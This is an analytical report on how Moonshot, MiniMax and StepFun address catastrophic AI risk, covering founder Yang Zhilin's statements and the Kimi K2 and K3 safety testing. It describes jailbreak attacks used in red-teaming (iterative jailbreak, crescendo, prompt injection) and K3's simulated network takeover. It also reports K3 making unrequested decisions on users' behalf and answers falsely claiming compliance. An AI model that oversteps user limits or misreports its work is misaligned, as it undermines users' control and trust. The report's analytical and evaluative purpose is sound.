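# What Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun say about catastrophic AI risk

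## The three companies and what counts as speaking about risk

Moonshot AI, MiniMax and StepFun are investor-funded Chinese start-ups that train large AI models, the technology behind chatbots and software agents. All three say they are building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Some researchers and developers warn that such systems could kill people on a large scale or escape human control. The three companies have a reputation for saying almost nothing about these risks. Testing that reputation requires knowing who they are and deciding which of their statements count.

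### The companies

Yang Zhilin and three fellow graduates of Tsinghua University founded Moonshot in Beijing, on 17 April 2023 according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *月之暗面冲刺港股，智谱、MiniMax深度回调，大模型的“稀缺性溢价”还能撑多久？* (2026). Yang, born in 1992, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, worked at Google Brain and Meta's AI laboratory, and co-wrote two influential papers on language models, according to Tech Buzz China's *YANG Zhilin (杨植麟)* (2026). Moonshot's main product is Kimi, a chatbot and the family of models behind it, which first drew users because it could handle very long documents. The company released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026 with open weights, which means anyone can download, run and modify the models' parameters, and Moonshot cannot withdraw them. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot ranked it behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's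 GPT-5.6 at the time, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026).

The venture funds HongShan (Sequoia China) and ZhenFund were among Moonshot's first backers. Alibaba led a round of more than $1 billion in February 2024, and Tencent joined that May. *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO*, from the Chinese business outlet 晚点LatePost, puts Moonshot's value at about $4.3 billion at the end of 2025 and $35 billion after K3. The latest round valued it at about $50 billion. Moonshot reportedly plans to list in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027 and raise up to $5 billion. To prepare, it is winding up the Cayman Islands holding company through which its early investors hold their shares, and wants them to invest in the Chinese operating company instead, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that 钛媒体's *Kimi估值500亿美元，月之暗面为什么急着拆掉海外架构？* (2026)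 relayed in mid-November.

Moonshot's Chinese name means "the dark side of the moon", after Yang's favourite Pink Floyd album. "Just like AGI, you usually only see the illuminated side of the moon," Yang told an interviewer, adding that exploring the hidden side "aligns with our mission". The interview is probably from 2023, because Yang says in it that applications like GPT had emerged "since last year", though Tech Buzz China dates it to 7 August 2025.

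MiniMax is the oldest of the three and the first to reach the stock market. Its founder, Yan Junjie, was born in Henan province in 1989 and took a doctorate in pattern recognition at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He then spent about six years at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company best known for computer vision, where he became a vice president and led more than 700 people. He left in late 2021 to start MiniMax, according to Tech Buzz China's *YAN Junjie (闫俊杰)* (2026). Its products include MiniMax Agent, the video generator Hailuo AI, and Talkie, an app for chatting with invented characters. The company listed in Hong Kong on 9 January 2026. It then had 385 employees with an average age of 29, and more than 70% of its revenue came from outside China, according to Geopolitechs' *MiniMax Founder Becomes Second AI Entrepreneur to Meet China’s Premier*. Revenue for the first half of 2026 was $117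 million. The company was worth nearly HK$150 billion in June, but its shares had fallen sharply by early October.

StepFun has the lowest public profile of the three. Jiang Daxin, a former global vice president of Microsoft, founded it in Shanghai in 2023 and is its chief executive. In January 2026 Yin Qi, a co-founder of the computer-vision company Megvii, became chairman, responsible for strategy and technical direction. The same month StepFun raised more than 5 billion yuan from backers including Tencent, the venture firm 5Y Capital and the device maker Huaqin, according to *曝阶跃星辰或周一启动港股IPO！估值破800亿元* (2026) from the Chinese technology site 智东西. It raised nearly $2.5 billion more in May. 凤凰网科技's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026) lists several phone and component makers among the investors in that round, including Huaqin and ZTE.

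That fits what StepFun sells. Its chatbot was not in China's top ten in March 2026, but its models run on more than 42 million devices through deals with OPPO, Honor and other manufacturers, according to DoNews' *阶跃星辰冲刺港股，起底第三股的底牌与悬念* (2026). It also releases models openly, including Step 3.7 Flash, a model for software agents that came out in May 2026. In June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that StepFun was about to apply for a Hong Kong listing at a valuation of up to $12 billion. The company is still small by revenue, with nearly 500 million yuan in 2025 and about 1.2 billion expected for 2026.

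### Kinds of danger, and the documents that deal with them

Superintelligence, the stage beyond AGI, is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. A founder can aim for AGI without ever mentioning superintelligence, though it may follow soon after AGI if AI systems start doing the research that produces better AI.

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death or harm on a similar scale. One route is misuse, where people deliberately use AI to do harm, for example in a cyberattack or in making a weapon. Another is loss of control, where AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. A malfunction doesn't count as loss of control if people can still stop it, as when an agent deletes the wrong files before its owner switches it off.

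The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A developer can guard against misuse by training a model to refuse, removing dangerous material from the training data, or checking who the users are. These measures do little to stop a system from pursuing something no user asked for.

Content safety means keeping a model from producing illegal, politically forbidden or offensive output. A model can be excellent at this and still be dangerous. For example, it may refuse every question about a banned political subject but help a skilled attacker break into a power company's network.

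The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". A company that reports progress in *anquan* may mean polite answers, protected customer data, servers secured against intruders, or AI that stays under human control, and readers can tell which only from the rest of the sentence.

Developers who discuss catastrophic risk publicly mostly do so in two kinds of document. One is the system card, a report published with a model that describes its safety tests and their results. A good one specifies which dangerous abilities the testers looked for, whether the model's safeguards were on during the tests, how the model did, and what the developer changed as a result. An ordinary technical report, by contrast, covers design, training and benchmark scores, and may contain no safety tests.

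A frontier safety framework is more general, and the developer writes it in advance. It sets out dangerous capabilities, the tests for them, and threshold commitments. A threshold commitment is a published promise to do something specific, such as withhold a model, if a test shows a stated level of danger. Outsiders can compare a new model's system card with the framework to see whether the developer kept its commitments. For a model with open weights, the commitment has to take effect before release, because the developer can't withhold the weights afterwards.

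### A scale for statements

Statements about AI risk range from routine assurances about bad language to promises that could prevent a company from launching a product. This report uses a four-step scale to distinguish them. The examples in the table are invented.

| Step | What the statement does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Content safety | Deals only with illegal, forbidden or offensive output | "Our model declines vulgar and unlawful requests." |
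| 2. Misuse | Names harm that people could do on purpose with the model | "A criminal could ask this model how to make a toxin, so we tested its chemistry answers." |
| 3. Loss of control | Names the possibility that people cannot correct or stop an AI | "A system that improves itself may one day resist being switched off." |
| 4. Threshold commitment | Promises a specific action if a test shows a stated level of danger | "If the model can copy itself to an outside server unaided in our tests, we will not release its weights." |

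The sentence on vulgar requests ranks lowest, however strictly the company enforces it, because the only harm it covers is the text itself. The toxin sentence involves a person with a purpose and a harm in the physical world. It also mentions a test, but no result would oblige the company to do anything, so it ranks no higher than misuse. In the sentence on self-improvement, the danger comes from the system, not from a malicious user. The last example specifies a test, a level of danger and a consequence, so a reader could later find out whether the company had broken the promise. It would rank lower if any of those parts were missing. For example, "We will weigh the risks carefully before each release" doesn't commit the company to anything.

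A statement must name a danger to be placed on the scale. A promise to "develop AI responsibly for the benefit of humanity" does not count, and neither does talk of AGI as a goal, however ambitious.

The ordering awkwardly ranks a threshold commitment that concerns only misuse above a frank warning about loss of control, although misuse is the narrower danger. Threshold commitments rank highest because they are the only kind of statement that binds the speaker. But a company could reach the top step without mentioning loss of control, so the report needs to state which danger the company has in mind along with its step.

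Who is speaking also matters. A founder's worry in an interview may reach the same step on the scale as a written company policy, but it commits the company to much less. The scale doesn't measure sincerity either, because a founder may worry without saying so or sign a pledge cynically.

### What silence can and cannot show

A company counts as silent about catastrophic risk if nothing in its public record goes beyond content safety. A single dated statement can disprove silence, but no search can fully prove it, so a researcher has to check the places where a statement would most likely appear: release announcements, technical reports, model download pages, company policies, founders' interviews and speeches, listing documents, and the signatories of public pledges. The search has to cover Chinese as well as English, because founders speak at greatest length to Chinese journalists. It also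 has to include terms for specific dangers, such as *shikong* (失控, "loss of control"), and not just *anquan* (安全, "safety" or "security").

Translation errors can distort the record in either direction. Tech Buzz China says MiniMax has 2.36 billion users, more than a quarter of humanity, while Geopolitechs gives 212 million. The larger figure probably comes from a mistranslation of the Chinese unit *yi* (a hundred million), which turned 2.36 *yi*, or 236 million, into 2.36 billion. A numerical error that large is easy to catch, but it is harder to spot "security" mistranslated as "safety", or an old interview published under a new date, like Yang's remark about the moon. If a founder seems to have grown more or less worried over the years, the first thing to check is when he made each remark.

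A careful search that finds nothing supports only a limited conclusion, and its strength depends on how likely the company was to speak up if it had something to report. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a silent company privately tests for catastrophic risks are the prior odds multiplied by the probability that a company that tests stays silent, divided by the probability that one that doesn't test stays silent. Suppose the chance of private testing is 50% before the search, and companies that don't test stay silent 95% of the time. If companies that test stay silent 80% of the time, silence lowers the chance of private testing only to about 46%. If they stay silent just 20% of the time, it falls to about 17%. These figures are made up, but they show why the absence of safety results from a system card, where they belong, is far stronger evidence than their absence from a speech.

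In the sentence that Geopolitechs quotes from his speech at MiniMax's listing, for example, Yan praised the young team's "world-leading multimodal capabilities", meaning models that handle sound and images as well as text, and the company's 200 million users. Few founders would discuss catastrophic risk at a listing. Ten days later Yan spoke at a meeting that China's premier, Li Qiang, had called to discuss the government's work report and the next five-year plan. The official account names him among the speakers but merges everyone's remarks into a summary about the economy, so the published record doesn't show whether he raised the dangers of AI.

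Moonshot offers a clearer example of why a missing statement is weak evidence that a company is doing nothing. When 晚点LatePost reported in September 2026 that Moonshot had filed confidentially for its Hong Kong listing that week, the company replied that it did not comment on market rumours and had nothing to disclose. If the report was right, Moonshot was declining to confirm one of the largest steps in its history. It could also be testing for dangerous capabilities without saying so. The confidential filing also makes the public record uneven, because MiniMax had to publish a prospectus setting out its risks for investors before it could list, but Moonshot's equivalent is not yet public.

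## Moonshot's founder: Yang Zhilin on AGI, fear and progress

Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said at a conference in Beijing on 10 January 2026 that AGI could threaten humanity, while arguing that people should continue developing it. The remark was unusual for him. In 2024 he spoke of AGI mainly as an engineering problem, and the published accounts of two speeches and an interview he gave in March 2026 contain no mention of danger.

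### Interviews in 2024 and 2025

In February 2024 Overseas Unicorn, a Chinese publication about technology investing, asked Yang how a new company could overtake OpenAI, in an interview that ChinaTalk published in English as *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*. Yang didn't define AGI or give a date for it, but he described two obstacles. The first was finding a way for a single model to represent everything, from a book to a three-dimensional scene to the files on a hard drive. The second was a shortage of data. He compared AI to a black box with a power cable and a data cable, and said the next generation would have to run with the data cable unplugged. Perhaps by 2025 or 2026, he said, models would do most of their computing on data they had generated themselves.

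Yang thought that models from about the level of "GPT-6" should be able to evolve on their own and exceed human capability. Many safety researchers consider this the most dangerous step in AI development, because a system that improves itself could advance faster than people can check it. Yang mentioned it when asked about hiring, as a reason an AGI company would not need many employees.

The interviewers came closest to the subject of danger when they asked whether Yang had considered AGI's ultimate impact on society. He talked about higher productivity, changing values, and people spending less time working for money and more time in virtual worlds.

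They also asked about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, which Anthropic had been emphasising. Yang called it a matter of trust. He said nobody would need interpretability if a model almost never made things up, because all its answers would be correct. But safety researchers also want to look inside models to find out whether they are pursuing aims that their answers don't reveal, and a model that gets every fact right could still have such an aim. Yang was just as confident about alignment, the work of making a model behave as people intend. He expected it to improve with scale, given the right data.

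Eight days later Tencent News published a longer interview by the journalist Zhang Xiaojun, in which Yang did forecast "some degree of AGI" within three years. He meant AI that could do many of the things people do today, perhaps better, and by that loose standard he was right.

Zhang also asked Yang what he thought of the repeated calls for AI safety from Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer. Yang replied that Hinton's concern showed great confidence in how capable the technology would become. That may be true of Hinton, but it doesn't address whether his warnings are right. Zhang then asked what Yang would do to protect humanity if he came to run the leading AI company. Yang thought it was too early to say, but said Moonshot was willing to work with others and to build more safety measures into its models. When she asked what he would least like to see come of AGI, he named nothing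 and said he was optimistic.

In November 2024, when Moonshot presented a mathematical reasoning model to the press, Yang said AGI was still at an early stage. None of the questions the technology outlet APPSO published from the event was about danger. Asked about competition with ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, Yang said AGI would be a great outcome no matter who achieved it. Someone worried about losing control of AI would be unlikely to say that, because they would think the outcome depended on how carefully the winner had worked.

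Zhang interviewed Yang again in the summer of 2025, after the release of Kimi K2. That conversation is known for the phrase "the beginning of infinity", which is also the title of a 2011 book by the physicist David Deutsch. Deutsch argues that problems are inevitable but that people can solve them by creating new knowledge, and he rejects the idea that a society becomes safer by avoiding whatever it doesn't yet understand. The phrase suggests that progress has no end point at which AGI would be complete, but it doesn't mention danger. Yang made a very similar case five months later and included the danger.

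### The AGI-Next talk

Tsinghua University and Zhipu, a rival developer, held the AGI-Next summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Most of Yang's talk there was technical, about how to get more intelligence out of limited data and handle very long texts. Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026) contains a rough English translation of the transcript that the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI prepared. It includes the whole passage on risk, which ChinaTalk cut to a sentence.

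Near the end, Yang turned to taste and values. He said making a model is essentially "creating a worldview", because its makers decide how a good AI should perform and what values it should pursue. He then told the audience about a conversation he had with Kimi.

Yang reported that the question was about "AGI/ASI" (ASI is artificial superintelligence), which might bring a better future in which "we can explore the universe together" but could also threaten humanity. He evidently went on to ask whether development should continue, because the answer addresses that. He did not say how the threat might arise, for example from terrorists with a weapon or from a system that nobody could switch off.

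jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, gives the impression that Chinese AI companies are becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they believe in AGI but do not yet take superintelligence seriously. Yang is at most a partial exception. He mentioned superintelligence, but he joined it to AGI with a slash and did not discuss it separately, although people would find it much harder to correct than AGI.

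Yang said that AI might be more than an ordinary tool because it could raise the limits of human civilisation, extending human thought to cancers that doctors cannot yet cure, to energy, and to social problems that call for better design. He argued that development should continue despite the risks, because stopping would mean giving up those higher limits. He said that all technological breakthroughs carry risk and that "we cannot stagnate out of fear". In his view, people should not fear these risks and might manage them well along the way. He hoped to keep improving Kimi over the next ten to twenty years, from K4 and K5 up to K100.

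It is unclear where Kimi's answer stops and Yang's own opinion starts. In the English transcript, the decisive sentence begins "my answer is", and the speaker could be either of them. Kimi is also Yang's own English name. ChinaTalk treats the argument as a quotation from the model. Either way, Yang endorsed it. He called the answer very enlightening and based the end of his talk on it.

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

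1. AGI could raise the upper bound of what human civilisation can achieve.
2. To give up developing AGI is to give up that upper bound.
3. AGI may also threaten humanity.
4. Every technological breakthrough carries risk, and people may manage this one as they go.
5. Therefore development should continue, and fear should not stop it.

Yang's conclusion doesn't follow from the four premises unless giving up is the only alternative to continuing and the possible gain outweighs the threat. He left both assumptions unstated.

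### Options between building and abandoning

Yang could have found a different option at his old university. Tsinghua AIR, the university's institute for AI industry research, has proposed, among other things, that governments require registration of AI systems above certain capability thresholds, along with their open-source copies and derivatives. Governments would also set red lines, and operators would have to immediately shut down any system that crossed one, together with every copy. These rules would not require giving up AGI, but they would be hard on Moonshot because its models have open weights.

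Another possibility is to shift effort from making models more capable to testing whether they are reliable and secure. Zhang Hongjiang, a computer scientist and partner at the venture firm Source Code Capital, said in September 2026 that developers should immediately start putting more energy and money into this testing than into capabilities, according to Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* (2026). A company could also continue its research but make threshold commitments about what it releases.

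All of these could slow AGI down, but they would prevent it only in the extreme case. Premise 2 is true if AGI is abandoned permanently, but if AGI is delayed by five years, civilisation still reaches the same upper bound, just five years later.

Premise 4 leaves room for a middle option. Yang spoke of managing the risks during development, so his position is closer to continuing while managing the risks than to continuing regardless of them. On this reading, he was arguing against people who would abandon AGI out of fear, and his argument has some force against them. But it offers no guidance on how to manage the risks. He named no test, no limit and no circumstance in which Moonshot would hold a model back, so his argument is compatible with strict release rules or with none.

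### How much risk a large gain can justify

Suppose the choice really were between building AGI and abandoning it. Let *U* be the value of a future in which AGI goes well, *B* the value of a future without AGI, and *p* the chance that AGI destroys humanity, an outcome that counts as zero. Building AGI has the higher expected value if (1 − *p*)*U* is greater than *B*, that is, if *p* is less than 1 − *B*/*U*. If AGI would make the future ten times as good, building it has the higher expected value at any extinction risk below 90%. Hardly anyone would agree to a risk that high, least of all on behalf of billions of people who haven't been asked. A large possible gain therefore isn't enough to justify building AGI, because by the same reasoning a large enough gain would justify almost any risk.

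The comparison changes if the alternative is to build AGI later and more carefully. If the delay lowers the risk from *p* to *q* but loses a fraction *d* of the benefits, building now is worth (1 − *p*)*U* and building later is worth (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*)*U*. For example, if delay cuts the risk from 10% to 5% and reduces the benefits by 1%, building now is worth 0.90*U* and building later about 0.94*U*. Because *U* cancels out, building later is better in this example whether AGI would double the value of the future or multiply it by a thousand.

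That is the most serious weakness in the argument. People will not reach the upper bound of civilisation if they never build AGI, or if they build it and it kills them. A higher upper bound therefore also means that they have more to lose by building AGI too hastily.

Still, Yang has a good case that delaying AGI could do real harm. Cancer, one of his examples, kills about 10 million people a year. If AGI ended those deaths as soon as it arrived, a ten-year delay would mean 100 million more deaths, equal to about 1.2% of the people now alive. Counting only those now alive, the delay would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than 1.2 percentage points. If AGI could prevent all deaths, which now number about 60 million a year, the threshold would be about 7 points.

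Real cures would come more slowly than that, so these figures favour Yang. Someone who puts the total risk below 1% should agree with him that a ten-year delay would be a mistake, but someone who puts it at 20% and thinks ten years of safety work would halve it should disagree. A person who also gives weight to future generations will accept more delay, because extinction would prevent all of them from living. The disagreement is about how large the risk is and how much careful work would reduce it, and Yang gave no estimate of either.

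Instead he appealed to history, saying that all breakthroughs carry risk. They do, and people have mostly learned to handle those risks by trial and error. After a plane crash, for example, investigators study what happened and engineers build safer planes. This works when enough people survive the error to learn from it, as they will with most AI accidents. It doesn't work for an accident that kills nearly everyone, or for a system that people can no longer stop. Trial and error also takes time, and people would have less of it if models began to evolve on their own, as Yang hoped in 2024.

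### What it means to let the model answer

The fact that this argument came from a chatbot doesn't refute it, because an argument is as good as its premises, whatever its source. But Yang seems to have meant the source to add something. He introduced the answer as enlightening and spoke of AI as a key to the unknown "from Kimi's perspective".

Kimi's answer is very weak evidence. Moonshot trained the model, and minutes earlier Yang had told the same audience that training a model means giving it a worldview and values. By his own account, he was hearing some version of his company's outlook. The wording of the question may also have influenced the answer, since it came from someone working on AGI and chatbots tend to agree with the people they talk to. Chatbots also generate their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Yang said he often talks with Kimi, but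 he presented only one exchange. An AGI developer who wanted to know whether AGI development should continue would have learned more from a well-informed critic.

The device also leaves it unclear whether "my answer" is Kimi's or Yang's own. If it is Kimi's, Yang has committed himself to less. Nobody seems to have asked him which it was, and ChinaTalk does not list him among the participants in the panel discussion that followed the talks.

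Read more generously, the passage is good evidence that Yang had thought about the danger, whatever its faults as an argument. No interviewer had forced the subject on him. He was giving a technical talk to people in his own field and could easily have ended with his training results, but he told them that the technology they were all building might threaten humanity. Quoting a chatbot may have been a light way to raise a serious subject.

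### After AGI-Next

He did not keep it up. In March 2026 Yang spoke at a conference held by the chip maker Nvidia about how Moonshot had scaled up Kimi K2.5. In the report by 环球网, a Chinese news site, the talk was purely technical and dealt with replacing parts of model design that had been standard for eight or nine years.

A week later he spoke at the opening of the Zhongguancun Forum, a large annual technology conference in Beijing. The title of his talk, reported in *2026中关村论坛|杨植麟:以底层创新重塑全球AI技术标准,输出智能时代中国方案* (李, 2026), translates as "Open-source AI: accelerating the exploration of the upper limit of intelligence". Yang had also spoken of the upper limit in January, but this time he did not mention the threat to humanity. He defined making large models as turning more energy into intelligence, and described how to do it more efficiently.

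He also gave an interview during the forum, which China Daily published as *Moonshot AI founder talks about future plans as Musk praises work*. He predicted that the bottleneck in AI would shift from the quality of models to the speed at which companies can build "token factories", data centres that produce AI-generated text and code in bulk. As AI agents do more of the work, he said, tokens, the small units in which models read and write, could become equivalent to GDP, and in the long run economic output might grow several times over or even by orders of magnitude. He gave no date for AGI, and the article contains no question about danger. But if software agents produced most of the economy's output, people would badly need to be able to correct and stop them.

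Yang's only remark about danger to surface since the release of Kimi K3 in July seems to be in a short video that Nice科技AI (2026) posted on 29 November under the title *杨植麟称AI是文明放大器，风险不能说不存在*. In it he calls AI an amplifier of human civilisation and a huge lever. When the host asks whether it could destroy human civilisation, Yang replies that one can't say the risk doesn't exist. The post gives no recording date, so the footage may be much older, and may even predate the AGI-Next talk.

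Yang compares AI to an amplifier and a lever. An amplifier makes bad signals louder along with good ones, a lever moves when somebody pushes it, and neither has aims of its own. If Yang thinks of AI this way, the danger he has in mind may be what people do with it more than AI that escapes their control, but two metaphors in a short clip aren't enough to be sure.

By the autumn, leaders of other Chinese technology companies had publicly raised AI safety. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, refers to safety warnings from Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, and Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei. Yang would not have been alone in saying more, so his reticence since K3 is somewhat more informative than it would have been in 2024.

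### Whether his position has moved

Yang's two admissions are hard to place on the four-step scale, which sorts dangers by how they would come about. Both concern catastrophe, so they go well beyond content safety, but Yang doesn't explain in either one how the catastrophe would happen.

| Date | Statement | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Overseas Unicorn: AGI will change productivity, values and how people spend their time | None, because it names no danger |
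| February 2024 | Tencent News: Moonshot is willing to add safety measures | None, because it names no danger |
| November 2024 | Press event: AGI would be a great outcome whoever achieves it | None |
| Summer 2025 | Tencent interviewer: "the beginning of infinity" | None |
| January 2026 | AGI-Next: AGI or superintelligence could threaten humanity | Above step 1 and nearest to step 3 (loss of control), since AI itself is the threat |
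| March 2026 | Nvidia conference, Zhongguancun Forum and China Daily | None |
| Posted November 2026, recording date unknown | Video clip: the risk that AI destroys civilisation can't be ruled out | Above step 1, but could mean misuse or loss of control |

In February 2024 Yang thought it was too early to discuss how he would protect humanity, but by January 2026 he was bringing up the danger himself. His support for building AGI hardly changed. He told Tencent News that AGI would help civilisation reach its next stage, and at AGI-Next he argued that stopping would keep civilisation from reaching its upper limit. None of his statements comes near the top step, since he has never said what test result would make Moonshot withhold a model.

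Yang's timeline has become vaguer. He first forecast some degree of AGI within three years, then nine months later spoke of "early stages". Later still, he described a series of models stretching ten or twenty years ahead, without marking any point as AGI.

Yang's biggest reversal was on openness. In 2024 he told Tencent News that it would probably make no sense for a company with a leading model to release it openly, and that open models would stay behind closed ones. By March 2026 Moonshot was releasing its best models openly, and he told China Daily that open systems could come to dominate because more people would build on them. This matters more for catastrophic risk than his other changes of mind, because open weights can't be recalled once released. His reasons were commercial both times, first that a leader gains nothing by giving its model away, and later that an open model attracts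 more developers and customers.

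## Kimi releases from K2 to K3 and what outside testers found

Moonshot's Yang Zhilin said in January 2026 that people might manage the risks of AGI while they developed it. The company's technical report on Kimi K2, first published in July 2025 and revised in February 2026, contains safety tests, including a handful of questions about chemical and biological weapons. Kimi K3, a much more capable model, came out a year after K2, and its launch post and model card (the description on the download page) contain no safety tests. A week after the launch, British and American government testers reported that K3's safeguards had not stopped it from trying to take over a small simulated company network, and that it had succeeded on its own in one of ten attempts.

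### How Moonshot tested K2

Moonshot began safety work on K2 during training, according to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025). Staff wrote prompts about common risks such as violence, fraud and discrimination. One AI model rewrote these prompts to disguise the requests, for example as role-play or academic discussion. A second model answered, and a third judged whether the disguise had worked.

Moonshot then tested the finished model, K2, with Promptfoo, an open-source program that generates hostile prompts, and people reviewed the results. The tests included plain requests and several kinds of attack. In an "iterative jailbreak", software keeps revising a request until the model complies. In a "crescendo", the conversation starts harmlessly and escalates.

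| Category | Topics include | Passed, plain requests | Passed, most effective attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Hate speech, self-harm, insults | 98% | 65% |
| Crime | Chemical and biological weapons, cybercrime, illegal drugs | 100% | 56% |
| Misinformation | Invented facts, political opinions | 97% | 64% |
| Privacy | Exposure of personal data | 100% | 77% |
| Security | Malicious code, leaking of hidden instructions | 78% | 44% |

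Most of this is content safety, but the weapons questions count as misuse, which is step 2 of the four-step scale. So by the strict definition, Moonshot is not silent about catastrophic risk.

Still, the weapons test was too small to show much. For each attack, Moonshot used six prompts per topic if Promptfoo could handle the topic in both English and Chinese, and three if not. The crime category had 11 topics, and its percentages are consistent with 66 prompts per attack, or six per topic. K2 failed 28 of the 66 under the iterative jailbreak. Moonshot didn't break down the results by topic, so those failures could include all six prompts about chemical and biological weapons or none of them. Even if K2 passed all six, its true failure rate on such prompts could be almost 40%, at 95% confidence.

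A pass doesn't always mean K2 recognised the danger, either. Moonshot noted that some prompts lose their original meaning after several rounds of rewriting, which makes the answers less meaningful.

Moonshot compared K2 with Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini on coding and mathematics, but on safety only with three open Chinese models, two from DeepSeek and one from Alibaba. K2 passed 92% of the harmful-content prompts under the iterative jailbreak, while none of the others passed more than 75%. But under prompt injection, another attack, it passed only 76% of the crime prompts, while Alibaba's Qwen3 passed 98%.

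Moonshot also tested K2 as a chatbot, although it had built the model to act as an agent that carries out tasks with software tools. K2's training drew on more than 3,000 real tools and 20,000 invented ones. Moonshot said some of Promptfoo's tests involve tools and suit agents better, and that these "may have limited relevance" to a base language model. One test topic, "excessive agency", sounds like a check on whether an AI oversteps its authority, but Moonshot grouped it with misinformation and gave no separate result.

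The K2 report treats deception as an engineering problem. While training K2 to follow complicated instructions, Moonshot added a check for answers that falsely claim to have followed them. Researchers who worry about loss of control are concerned about the same behaviour in more capable systems, because people can't correct a failure that the system hides from them. The report doesn't make that connection, and its introduction presents the belief that agents could "acquire superhuman capabilities" by learning from their own experience as an attraction.

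Moonshot released two versions of K2, a base model and the finished model it trained from that base. The published safety results cover only the finished model, but anyone who wanted K2 without its safety training could download the base model.

### What Moonshot published with K3

Moonshot's later models were better suited to long tasks. Moonshot released K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested it on hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. CAISI found that it was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but that it was behind the leading American models and only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on a later model, says the field is moving quickly towards systems that break complex problems into plans and carry out long sequences of actions.

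In *Kimi K3* (2026), its launch post of 16 July, Moonshot AI advertised long engineering sessions with "minimal human oversight". In one 48-hour run, K3 designed a computer chip for a tiny model built like itself and tested the design in simulation. Late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the small programs that run a model's calculations on its chips.

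That last detail is relevant to loss of control because it is an early and limited form of AI helping to build better AI. K3 also came second of six models on PostTrainBench, which measures how well an agent can train another model. OpenAI's frontier safety framework lists AI self-improvement as a danger to test for. Moonshot presented the same kind of ability as a selling point and didn't discuss what it would do if the ability kept growing. In 2024, Yang predicted that future models would evolve on their own, and he didn't treat that as a danger either.

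The launch post contains one warning about K3's behaviour, under the heading "Excessive proactiveness". When K3 runs into a minor problem or an unclear instruction, it "may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf". Moonshot attributed this to training that emphasised long, difficult tasks. It advised users who need an agent to stay within firm limits to write those limits into the agent's instructions.

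The warning is candid and useful, but the user can still stop the agent it describes, so this isn't loss of control. Moonshot didn't report how often K3 oversteps or how reliably written limits prevent this. Someone deciding whether to give K3 access to a company's servers would need both figures.

The model card, also titled *Kimi K3*, has no safety section. A footnote reports refusals on a set of 80 of Moonshot's own coding tasks, some of which concern cybersecurity. Claude Fable 5 refused one task and handed 13 to a fallback model, GPT-5.6 Sol refused ten, and GPT-5.5 refused three. Moonshot disclosed these numbers because they affect the score comparison, but gave none for K3. K3 probably refused few tasks or none, since refusals would have lowered its score too and given Moonshot a reason to mention them.

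| Document | Harms tested | Autonomy, deception or loss of control | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 technical report | Harmful content, crime (including weapons), misinformation, privacy, security | A training check for false claims; "excessive agency" as a test topic | Step 2, misuse |
| K3 launch post | None | A warning that K3 may take unexpected decisions | None, because users can still stop it |
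| K3 model card | None | Autonomy, as a selling point | None |

Moonshot may have tested K3's safety without publishing the results at launch, since it had put K2's safety results in a technical report. K3's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), appeared on 27 July, the deadline Moonshot had set for releasing the weights. Its abstract begins with the model's design and efficiency. Any safety results in the report would have come out 11 days after people started using K3, too late for outsiders to study them before the weights were released.

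### The British and American test of K3

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI studied K3's hacking ability together and published their findings on 23 July, before that deadline, as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used two main tests.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites, and measures how far the model gets towards turning each flaw into a working attack. The most serious outcome lets an attacker run any code on the target. The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The testers gave K3 initial access to the network and told it to attack.

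| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws turned into the most serious kind of attack | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete takeovers of the network | 1 of 10 attempts | 6 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

The ExploitBench percentages to one decimal place come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains that ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress on 16 separate abilities. A model can therefore score 32% without completing an attack, which is how K3 can have that score and a zero in the next row.

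K3 was well behind the American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking in June. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 of the network on average. The security company Irregular also found K3 clearly stronger than GLM-5.2. Its paper *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported that K3 could keep track of a long attack and recover from setbacks. On a harder set of problems, K3 made progress but had no confirmed successes.

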